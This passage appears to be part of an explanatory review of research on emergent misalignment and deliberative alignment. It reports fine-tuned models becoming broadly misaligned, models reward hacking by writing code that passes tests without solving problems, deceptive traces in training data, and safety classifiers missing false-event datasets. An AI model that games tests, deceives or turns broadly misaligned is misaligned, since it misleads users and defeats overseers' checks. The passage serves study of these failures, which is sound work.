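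Wrong answers about trivia, cooking and sports rules caused misalignment in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, so harmful content is not necessary for the effect. Harmful content, such as wrong advice that can hurt the person who follows it, may make the effect stronger.

Betley and colleagues proposed that the model responds to the apparent intent behind an answer. They tested this by keeping the insecure code but changing the requests so that users explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The resulting models did not become broadly misaligned on ordinary questions. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that, after the same training, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar educational framing.

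Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns about many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad answers makes the malicious or sarcastic ones more active. They tested this by changing the model's internal activity directly. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is causal evidence that such features affect conduct, but it doesn't show why one set of wrong answers activates them more than another.

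Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the model believes what it learns to say. They trained Qwen on 12 false versions of recent events and used an internal measure to estimate how strongly it still represented the true versions as true. Models that kept more belief in the true versions were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The researchers also compared two sets of training answers for each false event, one from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and one from a model given a coherent story in which the event had happened. Training on the story-based answers produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

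The false claim is the same in both datasets, but belief may not be the only difference between them. Telling a model to hide the truth could leave traces of deception in its answers, and the student might learn these the way it learns other traits in subliminal learning. The same concern applies to the deliberately wrong mathematics solutions.

Wang and colleagues' results also fit the belief explanation imperfectly, because subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of this difference, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent rather than misaligned. Another explanation, from *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, is that a model can learn general misconduct more efficiently and stably than misconduct confined to one subject.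 According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the question remains open because each account rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods.

Ordinary content filters are poor protection against the false-event datasets. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any of them, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%, though both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. An answer filter would have removed all the deliberately wrong GSM8K solutions. Developers who consider dropping an answer filter because it does not improve accuracy should therefore also test how dropping it affects the model's conduct.

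### Conduct learned from written reasoning

Training on rationales can also teach a model bad conduct even when the final answers are good. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment on "reward hacking", here meaning writing code to pass particular tests without solving the problem. A model wrote solutions under a prompt that encouraged hacking. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, deleted the prompt and trained models on the remaining 146 examples, including their reasoning. Every model then hacked more often than it did after ordinary training, which kept the prompt. GPT-4o also hacked more than before training, while GPT-4.1 hacked less because its initial rate was high.

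Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The effect also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the data, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain all of it. Training on the same answers without the reasoning would have better tested whether the reasoning caused the effect.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with or without the reasoning that preceded them. Qwen3-32B had written the answers after reasoning that the user wanted a false one as part of a game. When tested with the same game instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. The reasoning seems to have given the wrong answers an innocent motive. However, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned,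 so most of the improvement came from something other than including the reasoning in the training data.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that uses generated rationales to improve conduct. OpenAI used it to train its o-series reasoning models as follows:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it a prompt that raises a safety question, together with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy.
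3. Have it write reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
4. Filter the results with a reward model, a separate model that scores them and can see the policy.
5. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
6. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for feedback.

The prompt in step 5 omits the policy, so the model has to learn both the policy's contents and how to apply them. People wrote the policy, but OpenAI needed no human-written rationales or answers for this training. In one example, a user encoded a request for an untraceable way to pay a pornographic website and told o1 not to reveal the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, identified it as an attempt to evade the police, considered the policy and decided to refuse.

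OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on benchmarks including StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to prompts designed to get around safety training, and XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. OpenAI reported that o1 improved the trade-off between these two kinds of failure and that its training generalised well to unfamiliar safety situations.

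These results show that a developer can build an effective safety procedure around generated rationales, but not that generated rationales work better than human-written ones, or how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The compared models also differed in many other ways. A later study, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models and proposes a method to reduce it at inference time.

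Deliberative alignment and the reward-hacking experiment both generate reasoning under special instructions, filter it, and remove the instructions before training. The trained model can still learn the behavior those instructions encouraged, whether that is following a safety policy or looking for ways to pass a test.
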